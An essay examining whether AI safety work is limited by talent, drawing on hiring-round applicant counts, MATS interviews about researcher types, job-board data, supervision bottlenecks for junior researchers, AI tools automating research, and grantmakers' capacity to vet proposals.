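*Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* describes roughly 25 jobs, most of which attracted 300 to 400 applicants. One job, at Open Philanthropy, attracted more than 1,200. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* had made a similar complaint in 2019, describing 20 unsuccessful applications, but this time several employers responded with their own figures. The jobs were spread across causes, so the exchange is only indirect evidence about AI safety.

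In reply, one commenter guessed that more than 800 of the 1,200 applications had no chance, because people and automated tools send the same form to every vacancy they find. Even if that is right, up to 400 serious applicants remained for the post.

A staff member at 80,000 Hours had run five of its hiring rounds, which attracted 110, 91, 137, 112 and 107 applicants. These numbers are about a third of those the job-seeker reported, but they don't suggest a shortage. The staff member also suspected that many of the 715 vacancies then on the 80,000 Hours job board received few or no applications from readers of the EA Forum. Effective altruism had perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 members, far too few to send hundreds of applications to every vacancy. The job-seeker answered that she was counting all applicants, not just members of the movement, and asked whether any paid job on the board attracted almost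 nobody. 80,000 Hours didn't know, because the employers keep those records.

Animal Advocacy Careers, which recruits for animal charities, published about 3,000 vacancies from 2021 to 2024 and classed about 380 of them as high-impact. Employers re-advertised 18% of those, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The organization's representative argued that employers could struggle to find the right people while capable people struggled to find jobs.

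Re-advertising is better evidence than a manager's impression, since an employer does it only after a search has failed. But this comparison is partly circular, because Animal Advocacy Careers used known skill shortages to decide which roles to class as high-impact. A search can also fail because the preferred candidate wants more money or has no right to work in the country. Employers did not re-advertise the other 82% of the high-impact roles. The representative agreed that there were too few such roles for all the talented people who wanted one, and said that her organisation had therefore also begun to promote policy work and donating.

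### What a crowded hiring round can show

A round with 300 applicants is strong evidence that people want the job. Whether any of them can do it is a separate matter. If n people apply and each has an independent chance s of being suitable, then

chance that nobody suitable applies = (1 − s)ⁿ.

With 100 applicants and s = 1%, there is a 37% chance that the employer has nobody to hire. Zurek has heard that hundreds of people often apply for generalist jobs in AI safety, such as operations, and almost none meet the employer's expectations, though she calls her evidence anecdotal.

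The formula also shows why recruiting more applicants can help even when a round is already crowded. Doubling the applicants to 200, with the same share suitable, reduces the chance of failure from 37% to 13%. But it takes about 430 extra applicants for each extra hire, and the employer has to assess them all well enough to notice the suitable one. Approaching likely candidates directly, as Open Philanthropy did in 2018, could achieve as much with far less work for everyone.

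The difference in re-advertising rates is less striking when treated the same way. Suppose employers re-advertise only when nobody suitable has applied, and that the number of suitable applicants varies at random around an average. A rate of 18% then implies an average of 1.7 suitable applicants per vacancy, and a rate of 2.5% implies 3.7. A sevenfold difference in re-advertising could come from a roughly twofold difference in suitable applicants. The number of suitable applicants varies more between real vacancies than this assumes, and some of the high-impact roles probably had none while others had many.

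Acceptance rates also don't show how many suitable people end up without work. A commenter on the Centre for Effective Altruism's figures imagined 50 people with a particular skill who all apply for the only five jobs that need it. Each employer hires 2% of its applicants, and 45 people are left without a job. If there were 50 such jobs and all 50 people applied for each one, every employer would still hire 2%, but everyone would have a job. The commenter suggested surveying people in effective altruism to find out how many wanted a job in the movement but had not got one.

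The counts therefore rule out a general shortage of applicants in AI safety research in 2026, at least at the entry level, where fellowships recruit. Some jobs may still attract too few people, as Coefficient Giving's extended deadline for grantmaker applications suggests.

### Problems without vacancies

In the 2025 exchange, a colleague of the 80,000 Hours staff member argued instead that even if the movement had enough people, "the problems we're trying to solve are talent-constrained". On this view, the world needs far more people working on catastrophic risks, animal welfare and global health, whether or not effective altruist organisations are hiring.

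The colleague pointed out that almost all high-impact jobs are outside those organisations. A government department or company that hires someone to work on AI safety pays the salary itself, so another person works on the problem at no cost to donors. We can't infer from applications to a few well-known nonprofits how many suitable people apply for jobs elsewhere.

The argument is weaker for work that nobody will pay for. A problem can need 10,000 more workers even when suitable people are waiting for every funded post. By Todd's definition, this problem has no talent gap, because one more salary would quickly hire one of the people waiting. It lacks money, or somebody to set up and run the organisations that would spend it. It would have an applicant shortage only if few people were willing to do the work for pay.

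Plenty of people seem willing. One commenter cited effective altruism's 2019 survey of its members, in which the most common barrier to getting more involved was "too few job opportunities". A friend of the job-seeker, who had a mortgage and a child, thought effective altruism was admirable but unworkable for anyone who couldn't support themselves through a long and uncertain job search.

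## Do applicants lack the skills that employers want?

Hundreds of people may apply for a job without any of them having the right skills. This mismatch may exist in some kinds of work and not others. For example, junior researchers could be plentiful while security engineers are scarce, so the claim that applicants lack the right skills has to be tested separately for each kind of work.

### Three types of researcher

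MATS wanted to learn what employers were looking for so that it could decide whom to admit to its fellowship. In the winter and spring of 2024, its staff interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others for between half an hour and two hours each. They promised anonymity and, that May, published on the EA Forum what they took to be the consensus, so readers can't tell how many people held each view. They left out governance organisations because they had too little information.

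MATS sorted researchers into three rough types. Connectors link experiments to theory and open new lines of work. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next experiment. Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects or by communicating. Experienced researchers often fit more than one type.

| Employer or funder | Wanted most | Wanted next |
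|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical groups with under 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical groups with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The AI companies had long backlogs of experiments. Most of the smallest groups had formed around one connector, who already had plenty of ideas to test, and their founders could manage everyone themselves. These groups began to need amplifiers as they approached 20 staff. Funders of independent researchers thought they had enough talented applicants, but wanted more of them to propose work in a few established directions.

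Applicants to MATS did not match this list. Many hoped to become connectors, whom few employers wanted unless they already had a strong record. One interviewee said there were a lot of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. MATS decided to admit more iterators and to avoid rules that might exclude amplifiers. These findings are fairly good evidence of a skills mismatch in technical research in 2024, because MATS could compare the skills employers asked for with those of its own applicants.

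A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, objected that the team's most important vacancy was for managers. He or she added that the study seemed to undervalue research engineers, without whom one of the team's recent papers would have been impossible. A co-author of the study replied that this fit the findings, because each manager makes room for 5 to 10 more iterators, and a new safety team with that many iterators might need only one or two managers. The co-author estimated that each manager could still be worth 2.5 to 5 ordinary employees. MATS had ranked the types largely by how many people employers wanted. Ranking them by the value of one more person, which is closer to Todd's definition, might have put amplifiers first.

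### The jobs on offer by 2026

When MATS repeated its interviews in late 2025, technical employers still preferred iterators, according to its update on the EA Forum. But most expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the day-to-day running of experiments. AI companies now wanted iterators with unusually good judgement about which experiments to run, according to the update. Demand for amplifiers was growing too. Ryan Kidd of MATS, who had managed the 2024 study, told the podcast Into AI Safety that recruiting them was the "low hanging fruit" of building the field.

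In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), Zurek analysed the AI safety and security jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026, using the board's tags for the main skills each job required. Research was the most common tag, on 43% of the jobs. Policy appeared on 24%, software engineering on 21%, and operations and information security on about 19% each. Among 349 leadership jobs, 52% required management and only 9% research. The tags show which skills employers advertise for, but not which they fail to find. Zurek also expects senior jobs to be under-represented because employers fill many of them privately.

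Training is weighted much more heavily towards research than job advertisements are. In 2026, organisers of training programmes counted more than 20 research fellowships but only about seven for generalists (people who run programmes, recruitment, operations or whole organisations). At least 2,000 research fellows were expected that year, compared with about 300 generalist fellows. The job board carried an average of about 520 research jobs and 690 other jobs a year. That makes about four research fellows for each research job, but fewer than one generalist fellow for every two of the other jobs. The comparison is crude, because the other jobs include security and engineering posts that a generalist fellowship doesn't prepare anyone for, and because many employers advertise elsewhere or not at all.

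The same organisers reported that research vacancies often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attracted zero to five. They were launching a programme for generalists at the time, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. But employers who answered the 80,000 Hours survey in 2025 also listed great chiefs of staff among the hardest people to hire, along with Mandarin speakers, people with policy experience, and European citizens who understood AI.

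Some operations jobs are much harder to fill than others. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek writes that employers can usually find finance and legal staff outside the field, but want programme managers who already know it. Heads of operations are particularly scarce. Employers want someone experienced who shares their concern about AI, but mostly find junior people who share it or senior people who don't. An organisation without a good head of operations may be unable to take on more researchers.

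In policy, experience in government is scarce. Some of the people MATS interviewed in 2025 described technically strong candidates who didn't know which agencies existed or how Congress differed from the executive branch. These interviewees thought people learned such things mainly by working in government. Employers in the 80,000 Hours survey suggested that one to three years of policy experience was plenty. Other requirements have little to do with skill. Some government jobs are open only to citizens or to people with a security clearance, and many policy jobs are in Washington or Brussels. The evidence on policy jobs is thin, since MATS interviewed few governance employers and Zurek found very little recent public information about what those employers need.

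Information security appeared on 49% of the 645 jobs at AI companies in Zurek's job-board data, compared with 37% for research. Few AI safety programmes teach it. But this doesn't establish a mismatch, because the companies can also recruit from the much larger security industry, and the data don't show how many good applicants they get.

Applicants more clearly lack the skills for production engineering at the AI companies. Production engineers turn safety research into working parts of a product, and must make a model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions. According to MATS's update, people can't learn this work outside the companies and usually need years in the software industry first. The companies therefore fill most of these posts with their own engineers. Someone who did good research on a fellowship may still be unsuitable for these posts, and another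 fellowship of the same kind would not help much.

At least one employer had no trouble finding skilled applicants. A commenter on *A plea to the laid off from an ex-Googler* (2026), an appeal to technology workers who had lost their jobs, wrote that a recent hiring round had brought a "flood" of qualified candidates, and that the organisation had to reject people who were both exceptionally talented and exceptionally persistent. The commenter did not say what the job was, but the account fits the rest of the evidence if the job was in research.

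### How a surplus and a shortage coexist

If each person can do only one kind of work, a field can have too many applicants for some kinds while having too few for others.

| Kind of work | People able to do it | Funded posts | Hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior research | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Management and operations | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Security | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 115 | 80 | 55 |

There are 35 more people than posts, yet 25 posts stay empty and 60 people find no work. Adding 50 junior researchers would raise the number without work to 110. If 15 of the surplus researchers could do management and operations instead, hires would rise from 55 to 70. Research hiring might then rise too. If each manager makes room for 5 to 10 researchers, as the MATS author estimated, three more managers would allow 15 to 30 more research posts, provided that donors paid for them.

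Researchers can change roles, but many have reasons not to. Students who run university AI safety groups already do some generalist work. Most still aim for research, Zurek writes, because they usually study computer science or something similar and research jobs tend to pay better. The route into research is also clearer, since students can move from an introductory course to a fellowship and then to a junior post. Aspiring generalists have few such steps. Most fellowships select for research skills, so many generalists depend on personal connections.

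Those who do switch may not qualify immediately. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) collected 69 AI safety jobs from employers' own hiring systems. Eleven of them stated a minimum amount of experience, and the median minimum was four years. Eleven jobs is a very small sample, but a surplus of recent graduates can't fill posts like those within a year.

### What employers need and what the problem needs

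MATS described its 2024 findings as the "talent needs" of technical AI safety. A critic took this to mean the skills humanity needs to make advanced AI safe. MATS staff had meant the skills needed for the jobs and grants then available, and they changed the title after readers complained that it was misleading.

These two meanings can differ even if every employer answers honestly. An organisation forms around a research agenda, hires people to pursue it, and reports that it needs more of them. Funders see results from the agenda and support similar proposals. Newcomers go where the jobs are, and training programmes choose applicants whom employers will want. A few years later, the agenda has more staff and more vacancies, whether or not it was the best approach. Another commenter imagined a field with 10,000 people studying the inner workings of models and ten studying the theory of agents.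 A survey of employers would find nearly all the vacancies in the first area, even if the ten were the ones making progress on the hardest questions.

The critic thought something like this had already happened. The critic argued that new ideas from outside the established agendas would help most and that the field should encourage its most capable newcomers to look for them, but that everything those newcomers heard about jobs and grants pushed them towards the established agendas. In a related point about the method, a reader on the EA Forum compared asking an organisation how many connectors it needs to asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

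MATS staff disagreed with the critic about where the best ideas would come from. They also argued that people who took the critic's advice would find few mentors, employers or funders, and might work for years before producing anything useful. Kidd, who could recommend grants himself, was willing to consider paying for exploratory doctorates. He was not convinced that one to three years of unconditional funding would work for young researchers who lacked guidance and ways to test their ideas. The critic thought a doctorate would bring its own pressure to please supervisors and publish.

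Neither side could settle this with hiring data, because they disagreed about which research will turn out to matter. The 2024 interviews are good evidence of what would get someone hired, but much weaker evidence of a talent gap in Todd's sense, which concerns progress on the problem. In its 2025 update, MATS distinguishes more carefully between what employers want and what would help solve the problem. It reports that employers preferred iterators, but suggests that training people to set new research agendas might do more good than training more people to work on existing ones.

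### Do employers search too narrowly?

Posts may also stay empty because employers look for the wrong things and reject suitable applicants. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) explores this possibility through 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with heads of organisations and recruiters. One organisation received 670 applications for one special-projects post. A hiring manager said that at least 20 candidates in each round usually looked ready to advance. Yet several interviewees had noticed posts that stayed empty for months.

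Some of the employers' criteria were vague. One person who matches candidates with employers had been asked to look for "taste" and "judgment", with no agreed definition of either. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that mostly tested whether candidates had attended the right events, joined the right programmes and learned the right vocabulary. Three organisations admitted having trouble interpreting experience from outside the field. In the comments, someone who had worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly in government, reported repeatedly hearing that government staff were too rigid for AI safety. The commenter's own work had often involved new problems, little information and few resources.

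The interviews also contain evidence of a real mismatch. When one organisation gave candidates a work trial, people with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Employers who select by background could therefore hire weak candidates and reject strong ones. Most of the professionals had come forward after reading the interviewers' previous article on the problem, so the sample probably contains too few people who changed fields easily.

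Experienced outsiders are interested. The former Google employee who wrote the appeal to laid-off workers received 27 calls within 24 hours, according to *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post* (2026). But the callers would not necessarily pass a work trial.

The argument was sharpest over field-builders, the people who organise fellowships, attract newcomers, match candidates with employers and advise donors. Zurek had written in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that there were "close to no pools" of experienced field-builders outside AI safety, apart from effective altruism's own community organisers. When a reader found this hard to believe, Zurek replied that such people existed but were hard to reach, because they shared no professional community and their job titles rarely contained the word "fieldbuilding". Another reader was still astonished, and pointed to the Sierra Club, an American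 environmental group that has been organising people for about 130 years and has chapters in every US state, and to the labour, religious and voter-registration movements, which also employ experienced organisers. The reader suggested that if AI safety groups could not find any of these people, they might be looking in the wrong places or be content with the people they already knew.

Employers usually answer that knowledge of AI safety is one of the skills the job requires. A field-builder has to judge which kinds of people a fellowship should train, or which organisations a donor should support, and Zurek thinks that reading groups can't teach this. She had organised an effective altruism community and still relied on a six-month, full-time fellowship to make the move. Some people in the field also worry that an outsider who doesn't share its concerns will keep reopening basic questions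 of strategy, or will later move to a post with more influence. One hiring manager at a small governance group was more moderate, saying that candidates didn't need to know the jargon or the prominent people but did need to have thought seriously about the risks from AI.

How long an outsider takes to learn the field therefore matters, and people who hire disagree about it. In interviews that preceded *New talent is coming to AI safety*, several interviewees said that a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist jobs in weeks. A reader who had run an AI safety group doubted this, at least without far more individual mentoring than anyone was likely to provide. One interviewee insisted that research managers need a research background, while another gave more weight to seniority.

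Some employers do hire from outside AI safety. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their users and developers, hired a people and operations manager who had worked in consulting, online retail and Singapore's civil service, according to *AI Safety Needs Generalists* (2026), the announcement of a panel discussion. MATS's *Recruiting Lead*, an advertisement for someone to help fill more than 40 posts in a year, describes a background in AI safety as a plus but not a requirement. But recruitment and personnel work probably transfer between fields more easily than field-building does. A grantmaker also told Zurek that experienced people hired from outside had not always succeeded. None of these accounts compares how often outsiders and insiders fail in the same job.

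Even if learning the field takes six months, an outsider hired today could be useful before some of the vacant posts would otherwise be filled. Employers have reason to wait mainly if they expect that she would take too much of her colleagues' time or would never share the organisation's aims.

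## Are there too few senior people?

In the 2018 discussion of past and future hires, Gregory Lewis explained his hunch that "talent constrained" fitted senior posts but not junior ones. He was referring to effective altruist organisations concerned with humanity's long-term future, including AI safety groups.

Lewis divided the organisations' jobs into "senior" and "junior", though he thought the labels fitted imperfectly. Organisations would hire nearly everyone who cleared the bar for a senior post, such as running a research group or managing an organisation's operations. That bar was high even for very able people. Those who cleared it needed little of anyone's time, because they managed others or could already work without much guidance. Many more people could plausibly do a junior job, but they expected to learn it under close management. Even an employee who did nothing except train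 juniors could not look after dozens at once, so organisations had to turn good candidates away.

On this account, somebody would hire one more person able to run a research group without turning anyone else away, but one more good graduate would mostly take a place from another, and the employer would gain only the difference between them. Lewis worried about a 23-year-old management consultant who hears that these organisations need good people, gives up a promising career and then applies for a long time without success. He wanted employers to describe exactly whom they would always hire and to publish the number of applicants per place for junior posts.

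Not every employer at the time was short of senior people. *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* quotes a manager at Rethink Priorities and two other charities who had no trouble finding junior staff and had so far been lucky to receive enough strong senior applications too.

### How supervision limits hiring

The fullest recent account comes from MATS, for which John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. Teichman summarised his impressions, which are weakest on governance, and did not count how many people held each view. He mainly concluded that the field attracts many talented beginners but has too few people to supervise them. This finding is more believable because it is slightly awkward for MATS, which trains beginners.

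The argument is that each senior researcher has time to guide only a few juniors well, even when the employer has money to hire more. An organisation that grows too fast also overloads its existing staff. Employers therefore look for people who need little guidance and can choose their own research questions. They prefer candidates whom they or a trusted colleague have worked with, since a bad hire would use up scarce supervision. So a newcomer who would have become independent after a few years of guidance doesn't get the job that would have provided it. A few years later, the field has fewer supervisors than it could have had, and employers still have the same reason to avoid beginners.

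Nothing can quickly replace this guidance. In an older comment, Kidd wrote that producing a researcher takes a long time, that many drop out, and that much of what they need to learn is hard to write down. They often have to learn it by working with one of a small group of mentors.

A rough calculation shows why an employer might avoid beginners. In the argument over the 2018 survey, one participant valued a month of senior time at five months of junior time. At that rate, a junior who takes up more than a fifth of a senior colleague's time, or one day a week, reduces the organisation's output for as long as she needs that much help. The employer could still benefit overall if she later became senior and stayed. But she might leave for another organisation, and an employer who expects very powerful AI within three years has little reason to train her for work she would do in the fourth. Each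 employer can therefore have good reason to avoid training people, even if the field would be better off if they all did more of it.

Whether supervision runs short depends partly on how quickly juniors become able to supervise others. McAleese's estimates imply that the field grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. If it had 100 senior people and 400 juniors and kept growing at that rate, it would need 40 more senior people in the next year to keep four juniors per senior, so one junior in ten would have to become able to supervise. If only one in twenty did so each year, there would be about six juniors per senior after three years. (This ignores senior people who leave and experienced people who join from outside.) One in ten isn't obviously impossible, but juniors can't reach that rate if employers won't hire them.

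Some evidence fits this argument poorly. A few of the larger organisations in Teichman's interviews had enough people to supervise newcomers, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. Kidd reported in the comments on his *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Mentoring a fellow for three months is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years, and MATS has limited room for fellows. Still, the field evidently has more people willing to supervise than MATS considers worth learning from.

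Zurek agrees that senior researchers are scarce and adds that research managers are especially hard to find. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* relies heavily on material from MATS, as she acknowledges, so it is not really an independent test.

### What AI tools change

Teichman's interviewees thought AI was making the senior shortage worse. When a model designed a program badly, experienced engineers noticed and told it what to fix. Juniors often accepted the code and built on it until somebody had to rewrite it. The organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

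Evidence from 2026 supports much of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from that June, describes how the company's staff usually progress. They begin with tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken button. Later they receive a goal and work out the method, and the most senior people decide which problems deserve attention. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has taken over much of this work, starting with the most junior tasks. By May 2026 it was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems, compared with a few per cent before February 2025.

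One of the company's experiments addressed a problem in AI safety itself, whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored each attempt by how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance it recovered. Two people recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97% in a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed every experiment. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Even so, the agents were running one experiment after another on a set problem, which is the work of the iterators most technical employers wanted in 2024.

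Anthropic has shifted its hiring towards experienced people, but less than some headlines imply. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes the co-founder Jack Clark as saying only that the company was hiring more people with a lot of experience, because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". According to The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, Clark said on a Bloomberg podcast that June that Anthropic was still hiring young people, often those who were very good with AI tools, but that some teams were taking slightly fewer of them. He was describing the whole company, so its safety teams may differ. Peter McCrory, who leads Anthropic's economic research, said that young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI had been finding work somewhat more slowly. But he agreed that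 the hiring boom of 2021 might explain this, and mentioned a paper that attributed it to remote work.

AI tools could make a junior a worse hire if they raise a senior person's output more than hers. Suppose they quadruple what a senior person produces and double what a junior produces. A month of senior time is then worth ten months of junior time instead of five, and the junior is worth having only if she needs less than half a day of guidance a week. But she may also need less guidance, because she can ask a model for help with a broken script instead of interrupting a colleague. If the tools halve the guidance she needs, she is as good a hire as before. In March 2026, 130 of Anthropic's research staff estimated how much more they produced with the company's best model than with none, and the median answer was about four times. That figure combines junior and senior staff, so it doesn't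 show whether the tools help senior people more, or how much they reduce the guidance juniors need.

Judgement may not stay so valuable either. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argued in March that AI was unlikely to replace the judgement of senior safety researchers within 18 months, and that the field should stop paying for more capacity to carry out experiments. Anthropic's results suggest that this judgement is already becoming easier to automate. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another model, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model from November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and its best from April 2026 won 64%. This is fast improvement,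 but it doesn't show that the models have better judgement than researchers, because the company deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly. A funder who pays for a five-year programme to train people in research judgement is assuming that the improvement will slow down.

### What "senior" means

People who say there are too few senior people may mean that candidates lack years of experience, research judgement or the trust of others in the field.

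If "senior" means having years of work experience, the world has plenty of senior people. *Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA* argues that management is a separate skill, and that effective altruism is so young that many excellent managers have never heard of it. The remedy is to recruit them and offer them jobs they can reasonably accept. According to *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, such people need a move that future employers will recognise as a step up, such as a post with a $2 million budget and at least five staff to manage. Few AI safety groups can offer that, because the average technical group has nine staff in total.

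AI tools may make it easier to employ experienced people from outside AI safety. Clark had planned to hire both engineers and legal scholars for a new Anthropic team on AI and the rule of law. He hired only the scholars because Claude could do enough of the engineering.

Research judgement, which people in the field often call "taste", is the ability to find promising questions, plan projects of a sensible size and decide what to do next without constant advice. A long career elsewhere doesn't guarantee it. The usual remedy for weak judgement is a longer apprenticeship with good researchers, which is slow and depends on agreement about who the good researchers are. People disagree about this. A commenter on Kidd's post accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems in technical safety. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two mentors, and that MATS had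 made a difficult decision with advice from experts.

Another commenter said that the typical MATS fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that half of the fellows could not explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd thought fellows had been improving, and cited mentors' ratings, coding scores and the jobs they went on to get. Someone who had attended both an early and a recent cohort guessed that quality had fallen slightly, but remembered more very weak people in the early one. Even if a programme produced many excellent machine-learning researchers, the shortage of senior people that the critic described could remain.

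A person can have experience and judgement but still lack employers' trust. Professors are an example, since they supervise research for a living. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, as saying that safety is a very popular subject in universities and that academia has no lack of students. But she compared academics' wariness of the AI safety community to people's suspicion of someone recruiting for a religion. Employers can be wary too. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* thought that recruiters who were unsure what a good candidate looked like preferred people they already knew. Joint projects, trial periods and references that employers can compare would help, and they take months rather than years.

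An employer who insists on all three qualities can face a severe shortage even if each is fairly common. Suppose 30% of 1,000 candidates have ten years of experience, 20% have good research judgement and 10% are known to the employer, and these qualities are unrelated. Only six candidates have all three. The employer could choose from 60 if it found a reliable way to assess strangers, or from 20 if it kept relying on people it knows but stopped asking for ten years of experience. These percentages are invented, and in practice people with good judgement are more likely to be known already. Still, an employer can often reduce a senior shortage by deciding which of the three qualities it actually needs.

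### Leaders and founders

A general lack of senior people should be easiest to see at the top of organisations, but the data there are poor. Zurek has heard of a few AI safety groups that searched for a leader for a long time, but she found no systematic evidence. She points out that a vacancy may go unnoticed when a researcher reluctantly takes over. In the 2024 survey of people running effective altruism's core organisations, respondents expected leadership and strategy to be the most valuable skills to recruit, but their answers were not specific to AI safety.

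There is even less evidence about founders. Zurek guesses that people start at most a few dozen AI safety organisations a year. She knows of no incubator (a programme that helps people start organisations) that has reported a lack of promising applicants. Kidd argues that the field gives founders less status than researchers and prolific writers, which drives potential founders away. He describes his post as mostly "hot takes" and notes that he has founded an AI safety organisation himself.

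The commenters disagreed about how senior a founder has to be. One advised people to get experience in the field before founding an organisation, and struggled to think of a successful one that had started without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Another asked whether Apollo Research had one. A third doubted that founders were still undervalued, because there now seemed to be so many. Nobody has shown that the field has too few founders, though it may well need more leaders.

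### Can juniors become senior quickly?

The shortage of senior people would be less serious if others could rise quickly, and some have. Neel Nanda was running a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models at 26, with only an undergraduate degree and about four years in the subject. He told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that he had joined DeepMind to do his own research and the team's leader stepped down a few months later. MATS reports that 10% of those who attended its programme before 2025 have founded AI safety organisations. It opened applications to the public only in 2022, so most of these founders probably needed just a few years.

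These cases show that people can lead without a decade of experience, but the field may still have too few leaders, since organisations also promote people early when nobody more experienced is available. Nanda himself gave most of the credit to luck. He said that people in a small, fast-growing field can soon be among its most experienced without being unusually good.

He has been an unusually productive supervisor, however. By the time of the interview, he had mentored about 50 people in four years, many of them for months rather than years, and seven of them were working at leading AI companies. He enjoys supervising but thinks many researchers do it grudgingly. If he is right, employers could get more supervision out of their existing senior staff by giving the job to those who like it.

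Nanda also advised newcomers to ask junior researchers for help. He said that someone who had joined his team in the past six months would often have more time than he did and could still be a good mentor to a beginner. If one senior person guides four juniors and each of them guides two beginners, twelve people receive guidance instead of four. This probably works well for programming and learning the literature, but it is riskier for research judgement, because the juniors are still learning it themselves.

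## Is there too little capacity to vet and train newcomers?

In 2019 effective altruism had billions of dollars, yet many able people who wanted to work in it could not find a job. In *EA is vetting-constrained*, the pseudonymous EA person (2019) blamed a shortage of people who could judge whom to fund. EA person estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations would have hired some of these job-seekers if they had been funded, and knew at least five of the founders.

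### The 2019 debate

The argument starts with a funder who cannot solve a problem alone, and so pays other people to work on parts of it and needs a way to tell whether they are capable. Companies judge this by reviewing their employees' work, and universities by prestige and rough measures of quality. The established effective altruist organisations relied on hiring rounds and grantmakers, so if there were too few grantmakers, good proposals would go unfunded no matter how much money was available.

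EA person considered two reasons why new organisations were not getting grants. Grantmakers might have high standards and believe that weak projects would do damage, for instance to the movement's reputation. Or they might be too understaffed to find out in time whether a proposal was good, in which case the safest choice was to withhold the money or give it to an established group. EA person thought both were probably true.

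Much of the evidence came from two unnamed start-ups. One funder interviewed the founders of the first and rejected them, explaining that it lacked the expertise to evaluate their kind of project and so relied more on references. The second start-up approached at least four funders. Three deferred to a fourth, which put off its decision from November to December, then until after the holidays, and had still not answered by March. It had admitted that it could not review the application properly. EA person, who stayed anonymous to protect projects that these funders might support, was hardly neutral. But high standards alone do not explain the two cases, since neither funder claimed to have assessed the project well.

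FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit that received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give to other researchers, has since described the same difficulty. It states in *Grantmaking* that it can consider only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, because its capacity to evaluate is limited. It planned to open the programme to public proposals later.

Several grantmakers commented on *EA is vetting-constrained*. The manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supports projects that build up effective altruism itself, disagreed most directly. The fund had just held its first open application round and received so few applications that the manager could have spent more time on them. It funded about a quarter. The manager was reasonably confident that another half fell short and did not investigate those further. The remaining quarter looked borderline, and investigating them only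 confirmed the manager's first impression. The manager concluded that the fund needed to mentor people and seek out projects, and reported a year later that it still received only about 12 applications per round.

This is good evidence that one fund had time to read its applications, but weaker evidence that it made the right decisions. Nobody looked again at the rejected half, and the person who checked the borderline quarter had also formed the first impression of it. The manager added that other areas had more new projects, so the result may not apply to AI safety.

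A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy thought "vetting" was roughly the right diagnosis but too narrow. Open Philanthropy had already made some of the easiest grants, and the next ones each took more work. One applicant might have a vague idea and need help sharpening it, planning the project and finding a team. Another might be working on the wrong thing, and the two sides would have to talk until one changed their mind. The grantmaker suspected that lowering the bar would be bad for the world but couldn't explain why. They wanted the movement to produce more experienced grantmakers and mentors.

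One reader guessed that they would do more good as a grantmaker, but did not know how to find out. Someone replied that the bottleneck was probably managing, trusting and vetting the grantmakers themselves.

Jan Kulveit, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought the scarcest resource was the time of senior experts with good judgement. A grantmaker who receives an ambitious proposal on AI alignment often cannot judge it and has to ask a specialist. Junior specialists hesitate to endorse such proposals, so the question goes to a handful of senior people who are busy with other work. On this view, hiring more grantmakers would help less than EA person hoped, because they would send their questions to the same senior people. Kulveit was working on a system to make better use of experts' time, with ideas borrowed from academic peer review.

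Another commenter doubted that funders need so much expertise, since venture capitalists are seldom the leading experts on the businesses they back, and many effective altruist funders relied heavily on the strength of the founding team. The comparison works better for a new charity than for research. An investor can watch a company's sales, but an alignment project may produce well-regarded papers for years without anyone knowing whether they will make advanced AI safer.

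A funder's shortage of assessors also depends on its standards. One commenter noted that a funder with no standards needs no vetting and that one with impossibly high standards can never do enough. This makes EA person's two explanations hard to separate. A grantmaker who backs anything more likely than not to succeed can decide many cases after an hour's reading. If she has to be 90% sure, the same proposals will take her many more hours, and she will seem understaffed because her standards are high.

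### Assessing people and teaching them

Employers who lack vetting capacity reject people who could already do the job, because they cannot tell who those people are. If employers lack the capacity to train newcomers, they reject even people they know could do the job after some months of guidance.

Assessing an applicant takes hours or days, while training one takes months. Several employers can also use the same assessment. If ten employers each spend two hours assessing each of the same 100 applicants, they spend 2,000 hours in total. One shared assessment per applicant would take 200 hours, though the saving would be smaller in practice because employers want somewhat different things. Employers cannot share training in this way.

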